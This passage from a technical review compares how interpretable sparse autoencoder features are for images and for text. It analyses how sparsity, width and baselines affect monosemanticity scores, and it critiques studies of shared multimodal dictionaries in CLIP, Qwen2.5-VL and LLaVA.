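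The text hypotheses are also easier to test. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, SAEfarer, lets users enter their own text and see whether it activates the feature, so they can replace "3–1" with "three to one" without changing any other words. Some image edits are easy, such as tinting ice green, but removing the sticks from a hockey photograph requires an image generator, which may change other things too, as some of Klotz and colleagues' edits did.

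Judges of text features have to know the language. The three annotators in *C²R* had high-school-level English, which is enough for match reports but perhaps not for features about legal or mathematical prose. Anyone can see that two pictures both show ice, but medical scans need an expert just as specialised text does.

### Speed, agreement and correctness

"Easier to judge" can mean that judges answer faster, agree more, or are right more often. An advantage in one doesn't imply an advantage in the others.

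Researchers don't seem to have timed people on comparable image and text features. The times reported for images are totals for whole sessions. Chiaburu and colleagues' survey, for example, took 25 minutes for two features, but it asked for predictions on hundreds of image cells, which is much slower than choosing between two sets of pictures. The text studies with human judges report the number of judgements but not the time they took.

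There is more evidence on agreement between people, but no measure of it has been reported for both images and text. Most participants in Chiaburu and colleagues' survey correctly identified the concepts as branches and water. Their predictions varied much more, with standard deviations in their scores of 0.15 for branches and 0.31 for water. People can therefore agree on a feature's name and still disagree about where it is active and how strongly. Colin and colleagues measured how similar people's descriptions of an image feature were, but nobody appears to have done this for text.

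In Paulo and Belrose's small comparison on text, the two people agreed closely with each other, but Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other. Both people were study authors, so they had more practice than the participants in the image surveys and probably more similar ideas of what a feature is.

People's accuracy was about 60% of the way from chance to perfect in Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice test with images, and 56% of the way in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test with text. The similarity means little because crowd workers in the image test judged neurons and channels using extreme examples, while the researchers themselves did the text test, judging SAE features using examples from the whole activation range.

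These tests also measure only whether the judge can predict the activation. Someone who thinks the hockey feature responds to ice will nearly always pick the correct picture when the alternative is random. To find out whether people know which attribute matters, a study would have to change one attribute at a time and ask them whether the feature will stay active. It could use Klotz and colleagues' edited photographs for images and single-word substitutions for text, but neither version seems to have been tried with human judges.

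## Matching sparsity and width across images and text

People might do better on image features than on text features in the same task because images are easier to judge, or because the image SAE is sparser or narrower than the text SAE. Sparsity and width change the scores even when the encoder and the judge stay the same, so a fair comparison has to control for both.

### How scores change with width

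*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports how the MonoSemanticity score (MS) varies with width for SAEs on the CLS tokens of a large CLIP model. Each SAE activates about 20 features per image. The table gives the highest MS in each dictionary, with BatchTopK before the slash and Matryoshka after it. The columns are expansion factors, and "last" is the output of CLIP's final projection.

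| Layer | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×16 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.61 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 17 | 0.65 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 22 | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 23 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
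| Last | 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The best feature's score mostly rises with width, but it summarizes a dictionary poorly, especially a wide one with many rarely active features. In layer 11 at ×64, the best feature scores 1.00, while the average is 0.03.

Mean MS, by contrast, rises and then falls for the Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer, from 0.16 at ×1 to 0.23 at ×4 and 0.13 at ×64. Pach and colleagues report the same pattern across the whole distribution, with scores improving up to an expansion factor of 4 and then declining below their ×1 level. The mean doesn't always end lower than it started. For the Matryoshka SAE on layer 22, it is 0.17 at ×1 and 0.18 at ×64. The number of high-scoring features keeps growing with width, so researchers who count those features will rate wide dictionaries more favorably than researchers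 who average over all features.

### How scores change with sparsity

Pach and colleagues also varied K, the number of features the SAE keeps per image, for Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer. The images-per-feature column is calculated from L0, assuming 768 features and the 50,000 images used for scoring.

| K | Images per feature | Variance explained | Mean MS | Best MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
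| 10 | 645 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1,300 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 3,260 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The preprint gives an expansion factor of 16 for this experiment, but that is probably a mistake. The K = 20 row matches the ×1 SAE on every number, whereas the ×16 SAE explains 77.6% of the variance. The width was therefore almost certainly 768.

Mean MS falls by a factor of five between K = 1 and K = 50, a much larger change than width produces. Pach and colleagues don't recommend K = 1, because the reconstruction is so poor, and they chose K = 20 as a compromise. The high score at K = 1 should also be read with caution, because the SAE has to describe each picture with a single feature, which amounts to sorting pictures into 768 groups. That favours a high MS, since MS compares whole pictures. With K = 20, one feature can represent the snow and another the dog, and the pictures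 that share only snow will look less alike. The drop in MS may partly reflect the SAE representing different parts of a picture with different features, as it is meant to do.

Fewer images per feature can't explain the whole effect either. The ×16 Matryoshka SAE with K = 20 has an average density of 0.16%, close to the 0.12% of the ×1 SAE with K = 1. Yet on the same layer, with the same judge and images, its mean MS is 0.19, about half that of the ×1 SAE.

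### What is known for language models

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained the largest set of comparable SAEs for text for *SAEBench*. It contains more than 200 SAEs of seven types, trained on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. The researchers found that many of the benchmark's scores correlate strongly with sparsity, so they advise developers of new SAEs to train several with L0 between 20 and 200 and compare them with baselines over the same range. Earlier studies had found the most interpretable features in that range. Comparing SAEs at only one L0 makes it easy to mistake the effect of sparsity for that of a better method.

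Width seems to help on at least one text benchmark. *CE-Bench* (2025), which predicts interpretability from contrasting texts, scored JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and the wider ones consistently scored higher. These widths correspond to expansion factors of about 2 to 28, a range in which mean MS for CLIP first rises and then falls. Because the two scores measure different things, this contrast doesn't show that text and images respond to width in opposite ways. Results on images also depend on the measure, and Klotz and colleagues found that wider dictionaries followed changes in labelled attributes less well.

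*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) ranks the effects of script, wording, language and meaning on SAE features. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers used SAEs with a larger L0, and again when they increased the width from 16,000 to 262,000 features. Large effects can keep the same ranking across such changes even if their scores differ.

Chanin repeated the automated interpretability test from SAEBench five times on one SAE with about 65,000 features. The mean score was 0.839, and he calculates that two single scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the gap to be reliable, counting only the noise of the test. When he trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, the test scores did not reliably separate differences between the variants from the effects of retraining. A gap of 0.02 between an image SAE and a text SAE would therefore be weak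 evidence of a real difference, even with perfectly matched settings.

### One L0, several meanings

L0 counts the active features per input, so it depends on whether the input is a patch or a whole image. Colin and colleagues' dictionary of 7,680 features has 38 active per patch, so an image with 196 patches produces 38 × 196 = 7,448 activations. Pach and colleagues' SAEs on CLS tokens produce about 20 per image. The two L0 values differ less than twofold, but the activations per image differ by a factor of more than 300.

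One feature can be active on many patches, so L0 per patch doesn't determine how many different features are active in the image. The 7,448 activations come from fewer than 7,448 features. If every feature had the same density and the patches were independent, about 4,800 features would be active somewhere in the image. The real number is probably lower because neighbouring patches usually show similar things, but it can't be lower than 38.

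Image encoders with the same K may still differ in their total number of activations per image. In Colin and colleagues' study, DINOv2 divides each image into 256 patches, so it gets 9,728 activations per image, 31% more than the encoders with 196 patches. For text, the total depends on the length of the passage the researchers choose.

Some papers confusingly use "sparsity" to mean density, the fraction of features that are active. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that the "Sparsity" values in their main results are densities. Their TopK SAEs use about 2,460 active features per patch (20% of the dictionary) to reconstruct DINOv2 vectors that have only 384 entries. Their matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct the same vectors better with far fewer features, explaining 98% to 99% of the variance with about 100 per patch, compared with 91% to 96% for TopK.

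### Do images need more active features?

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source toolkit that includes over 80 SAEs and related dictionaries for image encoders. The paper argues that vision SAEs need many more active features than language SAEs. It reports more than 500 active features (L0) per patch for CLIP-B/32, a version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches, compared with 12 to 74 per token for SAEs on the small language model GPT-2. It calls the reconstruction comparable but gives no figure for GPT-2.

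Their detailed results include even higher L0 values. L0 is between 758 and 1,008 in eleven of the twelve layers for SAEs on the patch tokens alone, and between 718 and 2,068 for SAEs on the residual stream trained on patches and CLS tokens together. However, the patch SAEs in those eleven layers had almost no sparsity penalty, with coefficients from $10^{-12}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and explained 99% of the variance. In the remaining layer, the coefficient was $10^{-4}$, L0 was 89, and the SAE explained 72%. The high L0 therefore reflects the demand for near-perfect reconstruction more than the number of concepts in a patch. CLIP-B/32 vectors have 768 entries, so 768 independent directions are enough to reconstruct any of them exactly.

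The results for CLS tokens support the same conclusion. In the last five layers, ReLU SAEs use between 386 and 623 features and explain 65% to 88% of the variance. TopK SAEs explain 84% to 90% with only 64 features, so the images evidently don't require hundreds of active features.

Joseph and colleagues suggest four explanations for the gap between CLIP and GPT-2:

- Visual input may contain more information per unit and lack the power-law distribution of language, in which a few items are very common and most are rare.
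- CLIP-B/32 has only about 50 tokens for a whole image, so each has to represent more.
- The CLS token summarises the whole image and may need more features than a patch, especially in later layers.
- Training methods designed for language may not find the sparsest description of an image.

The CLS explanation has some support, since in the SAEs trained on both kinds of token, with nearly the same penalty throughout, the CLS token's L0 rises from 40 after the first layer to 1,189 after the last. But that explanation can't explain the high L0 of patches. The comparison between ReLU and TopK more strongly supports the idea that training is responsible, though the better method in that comparison also came from language research.

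To make the figures comparable, Joseph and colleagues also convert patches to text tokens. GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens, about 20 times as many as CLIP-B/32 has for one image, so they divide 500 by 20 and get 25 per patch, which is within GPT-2's range. This effectively spreads the 25,000 activations of one image over 1,024 imaginary tokens. It assumes that an image is equivalent to about 770 words of text, and they offer no evidence for this. The same conversion gives 37 to 49 for the L0 of 758 to 1,008 in the detailed results.

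Two other figures, 479 per patch and 120 after adjusting to the scale of language, come from dividing 122,631 by 256 and by 1,024. But 122,631 is the L0 per CLS token of an SAE for the image generator Kandinsky, and it is about two and a half times the total number of features in any of Prisma's own SAEs. Dividing it by the number of patches doesn't give an L0 per patch, because the SAE encoded one vector for the whole image. These figures should not serve as estimates for CLIP-B/32.

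In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the CLS tokens of encoders including CLIP and DINOv2, with expansion factors of 8 to 32 and K from 4 to 256 for the TopK version. The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction followed the same trend as in language models. This suggests that vision SAEs can work in the range that is normal for text, though it doesn't mean that both need the same L0.

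Joseph and colleagues observe that features in their TopK SAEs are still polysemantic at K = 64 and K = 128, and suggest that K should be higher. They don't score the features, and in Pach and colleagues' results on CLS tokens, MS falls as K rises. Still, too low a K could also force one feature to cover several concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. If the correct L0 differs between images and text, using the same L0 for both would disadvantage at least one of them.

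### The settings side by side

The table compares the main settings. Reconstruction is the share of variance explained, and a dash means the source doesn't give a single comparable figure.

| Study and SAE | Model and layer | Input unit | Width | L0 per unit | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues, both types | CLIP ViT-L, last | CLS token | 768–49,152 | About 20 | 67–79% |
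| Colin and colleagues, TopK | Six vision transformers, final representation | Patch | 7,680 (ViT-S: 3,840) | 38 | 71–90% |
| Chiaburu and colleagues, TopK | DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, last | Patch | 12,288 | About 2,460 | 90–99% |
| Same study, matching pursuit | Same | Patch | 12,288 | About 100 | 89–99% |
| Joseph and colleagues, ReLU | CLIP-B/32, 11 of 12 layers | Patch | 49,152 | 758–1,008 | 99% |
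| Same study, TopK | CLIP-B/32, all 12 layers | CLS token | 49,152 | 64 | 84–96% |
| Karvonen and colleagues, seven types | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Text token | About 4,000–65,000 | 20–1,000 | – |
| Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Text token | 73,728 | 160 | 85% |
| GPT-2 SAEs cited in *Prisma* | GPT-2 Small, all layers | Text token | – | 12–74 | – |

L0 varies by a factor of more than 100 among the image studies alone, so a difference in scores between an image row and a text row of this table would reflect the researchers' choices more than the two media.

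### What to hold equal

Suppose an image SAE has Colin and colleagues' settings (38 of 7,680 features active per patch, with 196 patches per image) and a text SAE has 65,536 features. The L0 that makes the text SAE equally sparse depends on which quantity is matched.

| Held equal | L0 per text token |
|---|---|
| L0 per patch and per token | 38 |
| Activations per image and per 32-token excerpt | 233 |
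| Activations per image and per 1,024-token passage | 7 |
| Density | 324 |

Equal L0 per unit is the most natural choice for features on patches and tokens. It favours the medium whose units are simpler to describe, and whether that is images or text depends on the patch size. A 32-pixel patch covers the area of four 16-pixel patches, so at the same L0 each active feature has to account for more of the picture. The fair counterpart to a CLS token would be one vector for a whole passage.

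If the image and text SAEs are matched on activations per input, the result depends on the length of the passage. The text SAE can use many features per token for a short excerpt, but only a handful for a long one. If sparsity affects text scores as it affects MS, researchers could raise or lower the text score just by changing the excerpt's length.

Density conveniently combines K and width into one number, but this hides their separate effects. At equal density, a wider dictionary has more active features per unit, which hurts it on any score that favours a low K. Low density also doesn't guarantee a sparse description. Joseph and colleagues' patch SAEs activate only about 2% of their features, but that is usually more features than the vector has entries. Density is more useful for choosing which features to score. Judges see very different examples for a feature active on one input in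 a thousand than for one active on one in ten, so the samples from both dictionaries should contain similar proportions of rare and common features.

Matching reconstruction means comparing how interpretable the features are in each medium when both SAEs preserve the same share of the activations. This favours the medium whose activations are easier to compress, because its SAE can reach the target with a lower L0. It also disadvantages SAE types that reconstruct less accurately but learn better features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared SAE types on artificial activations whose true features are known. With 4,096 features and L0 between 15 and 45, Matryoshka SAEs generally recovered the true features best despite reconstructing poorly. Pach and colleagues likewise found higher best scores for Matryoshka SAEs than for BatchTopK SAEs, although the Matryoshka SAEs explained about 2 or 3 percentage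 points less of the variance at the same width.

Variance explained isn't the only measure of reconstruction. Language researchers often put the reconstructed vectors back into the model and measure how much of its performance survives:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the vectors. The patch SAE with an L0 of 89 in *Prisma* explains 72% of the variance but recovers 98.9% of the loss. For CLIP, though, the normal loss in these tests is 6.76, barely below the 6.91 that a model would get by giving 1,000 classes equal probability. The percentage therefore describes a range of only 0.15. Next-token loss in a language model is a different task with a different range, so 99% on both sides would not mean equally good reconstruction.

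Equal width is easy to arrange but hard to interpret, because the same number of features can mean different expansion factors. With 49,152 features, an SAE has an expansion factor of 64 on CLIP-B/32 and about 21 on Gemma-2-2B. Many features may also never be active. In the third layer of *Prisma*'s ReLU SAEs on CLS tokens, only 2.5% of the 49,152 features are alive, or about 1,250. The L0 there is 712, so the average image activates more than half of the live features. A comparison should count live features, and if it reports the number of good features instead of their share, it needs a baseline of the same size. Olson and colleagues used such a baseline for features that cover a whole category of ImageNet classes, such as whales. Among 491,520 SAE features from all layers of DINOv2, 479 covered more than 99% of the classes in their category, compared with 6 among the same number of random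 vectors.

The amount of training data should also be measured in the same unit for images and text. Pach and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 4,096 vectors, or about 410 million vectors. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, with one CLS token each, so the SAE saw each vector about 320 times. An encoder with 196 patches per image would produce about 250 million patch vectors from the same images. Chanin used 1.5 billion text tokens for some of his SAEs. Matching the number of training steps would favour text over CLS tokens, because the text SAE would see far more distinct examples of rare concepts. Matching the number of distinct vectors would be better, although patches from one image, like tokens from one passage, are not independent examples.

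Since every choice of what to match introduces some bias, the best design would follow Karvonen and colleagues' advice and train SAEs over a range of L0 values and widths for both images and text. It would compare patch features with token features, using the same SAE type and similar amounts of distinct data. Researchers could then plot the judges' scores against L0 and against reconstruction, with a random dictionary of the same width and L0 at each point. If image features scored higher throughout, the choice of what to match would hardly matter, but if the ranking changed between settings, a result at any single setting would be misleading.

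## Direct comparisons of image features and text features

Training matched SAEs on an image encoder and a language model across a range of settings is a lot of work. Researchers can match some of the conditions with less work by training a single SAE on a model that processes both images and text, because the width, SAE type and training run are then the same for both media. If a feature responds to both, they can score it twice, once on its images and once on its text.

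### What a shared dictionary matches

A shared dictionary can still treat images and text differently. A TopK SAE activates the same number of features for every image patch and text token, but a ReLU SAE doesn't have to, so its average L0 may hide a large difference between patches and tokens. If most of the training vectors come from images, more of the SAE's features will probably represent images.

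Most of these dictionaries are also trained on activations from the language part of a multimodal model. Before that part, an image encoder turns the picture into patch vectors, and a small network projects them into the language model's space. Several layers of the language model then change the vectors before the dictionary receives them. In those layers, a patch usually receives information only from earlier tokens, unlike in CLIP or DINOv2. The scores therefore describe how a language model represents pictures and don't show how interpretable an image encoder's features are.

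### Image and text scores in Qwen2.5-VL

The clearest numbers come from *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026). Liao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 114,688 features (an expansion factor of 32) and 256 active per token. For text, they had another model write a one-sentence caption for each image.

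The MonoSemanticity scores (MS) in the table were calculated from ten examples per feature in each medium. SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and text together, embedded the active patches and words. Results for the ordinary SAE come before the slash, and results for a new type called S²AE come after it. The first two columns cover the same features, those for which a language model could summarise both the images and the text.

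| Layer | Features with both: images | Features with both: text | Image-only features | Text-only features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.510 / 0.546 | 0.872 / 0.896 | 0.495 / 0.517 | 0.873 / 0.858 |
| 10 | 0.501 / 0.534 | 0.868 / 0.903 | 0.487 / 0.445 | 0.863 / 0.888 |
| 15 | 0.492 / 0.518 | 0.869 / 0.881 | 0.479 / 0.441 | 0.864 / 0.914 |
| 20 | 0.490 / 0.501 | 0.862 / 0.875 | 0.470 / 0.454 | 0.870 / 0.905 |

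Text scores are far higher than image scores in every layer. At layer 15, the ordinary SAE scores 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. Liao and colleagues infer that monosemantic concepts are inherently harder for SAEs to learn in vision.

They cite Pach and colleagues for the score but don't write out the formula, and two versions of it are in use. The results suggest that they used the weighted average rather than dividing by the number of pairs. If the activations were rescaled over the ten examples, the weakest example would get 0, and the nine of the 45 pairs that include it would have no weight. Dividing by the number of pairs would then give at most 0.8, even for ten identical texts, but all the text averages are above 0.8.

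The score uses only the ten strongest examples, so weak activations on unrelated inputs can't lower it, and it is close to a plain average similarity. Liao and colleagues also ranked text examples by activation alone, but images by activation multiplied by how well the active patches overlapped with a coherent region of the picture. This difference should have helped the images, so it can't explain why they scored lower.

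### What unrelated images and unrelated texts would score

The inference is questionable because the baseline, the similarity between unrelated inputs, may differ between images and text. Unrelated ImageNet pictures have a similarity of about 0.01 under DINOv2 and 0.48 under CLIP, so changing the encoder can shift the baseline by about 0.47, more than the 0.377 gap between images and text at layer 15. SigLIP 2 is one model, but it embeds images and text with separate networks, so unrelated images and unrelated texts may not score the same. The results table doesn't include either baseline.

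A high enough text baseline would close the gap between text and images. As before, the correction subtracts the baseline from the score and divides by 1 minus the baseline. If unrelated images score 0.2, the corrected image score at layer 15 is 0.365, and the corrected text score would equal it if unrelated texts scored 0.79. The text baseline needed for a tie is 0.74 if the image baseline is 0, and 0.85 if it is 0.4. If the text baseline were any higher, images would have the higher corrected score.

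A text baseline near 0.8 would be high but plausible. The texts are all short captions that one model wrote in response to the same prompt, so they have a lot in common whatever they describe.

Text features can also reach a higher maximum score. If a feature fires on the word "dog" in ten captions, the ten active tokens are identical, and an encoder given only those tokens will assign them a similarity of 1. Ten patches of dog fur are never identical, so the text feature would score higher even if both features were perfectly monosemantic.

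The scores of 0.492 and 0.869 don't show that visual concepts are harder to learn until someone measures a floor and a ceiling for the scores in each medium. Running the same procedure on unrelated inputs would give the floor. For images, these could be ten random pictures, each with the mask of active patches borrowed from a different feature. The masks are needed because large hidden areas could make any two pictures look alike. For text, the inputs could be ten random captions, each with a random word marked as active. Ten pictures of cats with the cats marked, and ten captions with "cat" marked, would give the ceilings.

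### A shared dictionary on CLIP's two encoders

An earlier study, *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), did include random pairs. The study used one TopK SAE trained on the final outputs of CLIP's image and text encoders. The SAE has 1,024 features, the same as the number of entries in each output vector, and keeps 32 of them per image or caption. Each vector summarises a whole image or caption, which avoids comparing patches with words. This is the only shared dictionary covered here that was trained directly on an image encoder's outputs, although the text vectors come from CLIP's text encoder and not a large language model.

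For each feature, Yan and colleagues took the 20 most activating images and 20 random ones, and did the same for texts. A vision transformer embedded the images and a small sentence encoder embedded the texts. If $s^+_{ij}$ is the similarity of a pair of activating examples and $s^-_{ij}$ that of a random pair, their first measure is

$$\text{EmbSim} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\frac{s^+_{ij}}{s^-_{ij}} - 1\Big)$$

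with $m = 20$. The second, WinRate, is the share of pairs for which $s^+_{ij}$ is larger than $s^-_{ij}$, so meaningless features should score about 0.5. The table compares the SAE with CLIP's raw coordinates and two alternative ways of training. DeCLIP also learns from pairs of images and pairs of texts, and NCL forces the features to be non-negative.

| Features | EmbSim, images | EmbSim, text | WinRate, images | WinRate, text |
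|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP coordinates | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| DeCLIP coordinates | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| CLIP with NCL | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| CLIP with SAE | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On EmbSim, the SAE's text features look more than four times as monosemantic as its image features. On WinRate, the two are practically equal.

The difference probably comes from the division by $s^-_{ij}$. If activating examples are more similar than random ones by 0.1 in both media, EmbSim is 0.17 when random images have a similarity of 0.6, and 0.74 when random texts have a similarity of 0.135. These match the published values. Random pairs with a similarity near zero can also dominate the average. Yan and colleagues introduced WinRate because the scales differ between media, so it is the better measure for this comparison. Their main results average the two measures, which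 gives 0.385 for images and 0.675 for text and obscures the disagreement between them.

A WinRate of 0.60 is modest, though, since it means that two of a feature's top images are less similar than two random images about 40% of the time. The SAE also does worse on images than CLIP's raw coordinates, which score 0.65. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check either measure against human judgement. Their results do show that an apparent advantage for text can vanish when each medium is compared with its own random pairs.

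### Whether a feature means the same thing in both media

MS treats images and text separately, so it can miss a kind of polysemanticity found only in shared dictionaries, where a feature responds to one concept in images and an unrelated one in text. One of Liao and colleagues' S²AE features responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responds to city skylines in images and to descriptions of Pomeranians in text. Either feature could get an excellent MS for both images and text.

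Features that respond to different things in images and in text may be common. Liao and colleagues used language models to summarise what each feature responds to in each medium and compare the two summaries. Between 66% and 77% of the ordinary SAE's summarised features had a summary for both media, but the summaries were consistent for only 29% to 33% of those. So roughly half of all the summarised features appear to respond to different things in the two media. Some of the mismatches will be errors by the language models, since a summary of ten masked pictures can easily miss what the feature responds to.

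The summaries take several steps. Qwen3-VL-8B first describes the active region of each image separately, plus a one-patch border for context. A larger text-only model, Qwen3-30B, then describes the active words in each caption, summarises the descriptions for each medium, and compares the two summaries. Asking a multimodal model to summarise all the examples directly worked much less well. At layer 5, this direct method produced a summary for 66.4% of features, compared with 98.8% for the step-by-step method. For a feature that responds to Big Ben, the direct method found nothing in common among the images, while the step-by-step method found a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire.

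However, the 98.8% only measures how often the model gave an answer. People found patterns in most random directions in BERT, and a language model given ten descriptions may be just as likely to find one. Running the pipeline on sets of ten random masked images would show how often the model finds no common concept when there is none.

### What structured sparsity improves

S²AE is Liao and colleagues' attempt to fix the visual side. An ordinary SAE treats each patch on its own, so a feature for a park bench may also fire on scattered patches of grass. S²AE first groups an image's patches into 20 regions, using how much the patches attend to one another and how close together they are. It then adds two penalties to the training loss. If $s_j^g$ is the strength of feature $j$ in region $g$, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared activations there, the penalties are

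$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{es}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G} s_j^g\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j^g$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $G$ the number of regions. The penalties count only whether a feature is active. If a feature is active on four patches of one region, its strength there is 2, and it adds 4 to the first sum. If the four patches lie in four different regions, it adds 16. The first penalty therefore keeps a feature within one region. The second makes the patches of a region share features: four patches that activate the same feature add 2 to the sum, and four that each activate a different one add 4.

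At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The number of active features (L0) fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, and the SAE still explained more than 99% of the variance. But the same grouping method produced the regions for both the loss and the overlap test, so the overlap was bound to improve somewhat. Measuring overlap with outlines drawn by people would be a fairer test.

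The gains in MS are less reliable than they appear. For features with summaries in both media, MS rose by 0.024 on average, and it rose for text as well as images even though the penalties apply only to image patches. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that making features more monosemantic on images also makes them more monosemantic on text. But many features left this group over the same change. At layer 10, the share of summarised features that respond only to images rose from 18.5% to 50.2%, and the average MS of those features fell from 0.487 to 0.445.

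When the two groups are combined to cover all features that respond to images, S²AE raises average MS on images from 0.507 to 0.538 at layer 5 but lowers it from 0.498 to 0.489 at layer 10, from 0.488 to 0.473 at layer 15, and very slightly at layer 20. The share of summarised features whose meanings match across media also drops in those last three layers, for instance from 22% to 14% at layer 15. So outside layer 5, S²AE seems to leave a smaller and cleaner set of features for both media, without improving the visual features overall.

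### Sorting features by medium

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, counted a feature as multimodal only if its meaning in images matched its meaning in text. They examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 features in an existing TopK SAE on layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, with 256 features active per token. They gave a larger model, LLaVA-72B, the five images and five texts on which each feature had the highest average activation. The model suggested a concept for the images and one for the texts, or reported that there was none.

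Only 58% of the 5,000 features got a label, of which 2,291 were textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal. This is almost the reverse of Liao and colleagues' results, in which text-only features made up 5% to 7% of the total. The studies differ in their models and data, but also in their labeling rules. Liao and colleagues' pipeline nearly always produces a summary, while LLaVA-72B is prompted to report no visual concept when only a few scattered spots are highlighted. The proportions of visual and textual features evidently depend a great deal on how readily the explainer reports no concept.

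Lanza and colleagues also tested the two kinds of feature differently. They used detection and fuzzing only on the textual concepts, which scored 0.78 and 0.80. These scores are ordinary for text, close to the 0.81 and 0.83 they list for Llama 3.1 8B. For the visual concepts, they used CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model, to check whether a feature's images matched its own concept better than other features' concepts. The right concept ranked first for 45% of features with CLIP and 47% with ALIGN, and in the top five for about 80%. With an earlier method, the first-place figures were 15% and 13%.

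The study doesn't show whether image or text features are more interpretable, because accuracy at telling active passages from inactive ones can't be compared with a rank among several hundred concepts. The visual test is also fairly lenient because it reuses the five images from which LLaVA-72B derived the concept. The earlier method proposed 1,391 visual concepts, so each was ranked against more alternatives.

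The missing baseline for SigLIP 2 matters for how Lanza and colleagues decided whether a feature was multimodal. They compared its visual and textual concepts using the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, and required a similarity above 0.8 from both. Of the 249 features they tested, 132 passed. At a threshold of 0.7, 223 passed, and at 0.9, only 23. Either about nine-tenths of these features mean much the same in images and text, or short phrases easily get a similarity above 0.7 from such encoders. Given how often the summaries disagreed in Liao and colleagues' study, the second explanation is worth testing with random pairs of concepts.

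### Human ratings of both media in LLaVA-Next

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, had people judge the image and text sides of the same features. They trained ReLU SAEs on layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the language part of LLaVA-Next 7B, using 1.5 billion tokens from images and their captions and taking care to balance the two. Each SAE has about 32,000 features and an average L0 of about 5, which makes it much sparser than the Qwen SAEs, whose L0 is 256. Because they are ReLU SAEs, their L0 could differ considerably between image tokens and text tokens.

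Expert raters followed a version of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' protocol. For each feature or neuron, they saw examples from each tenth of its activation range, with images and text in separate displays. For each medium, they wrote an interpretation or marked the feature or neuron as uninterpretable. They then said whether the two interpretations matched.

Features were only slightly more interpretable than neurons, and both were highly interpretable in all five layers. The share of features and neurons with matching meanings in images and text rose with depth. Neurons were much more often interpretable for text only. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that neurons represent image information in a very interpretable way, unlike what researchers have found in language models.

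The samples are too small to say much about individual layers. The appendix lists 25 features and 50 neurons per layer, but its total of 250 fits 50 items per layer, not 75. With 20 of 25 features interpretable, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%, so a slight advantage over neurons could easily be chance. The study also has no random directions for comparison, and raters who accept nearly everything can't tell good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

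In two other experiments in the paper, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The model's accuracy on questions about images fell only slightly when they replaced the activations of image tokens, but fell nearly to chance when they replaced those of all tokens. They suspect that the SAE had seen too little text like the test questions. A shared dictionary can thus reconstruct activations from one medium much better than from the other, which matters for any direct comparison of their features.

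They also set all the image tokens to zero at a given layer and measured how coherent the model's description was. Doing this at early layers ruined the description, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference, apparently because the model had already moved the information it needed into the text tokens. Features on image tokens in later layers may therefore represent information that the model no longer uses. If Qwen2.5-VL works in a similar way, the low image scores at layers 15 and 20 would be even weaker evidence about how well the model represents visual concepts.

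### An image AIS next to a text AIS

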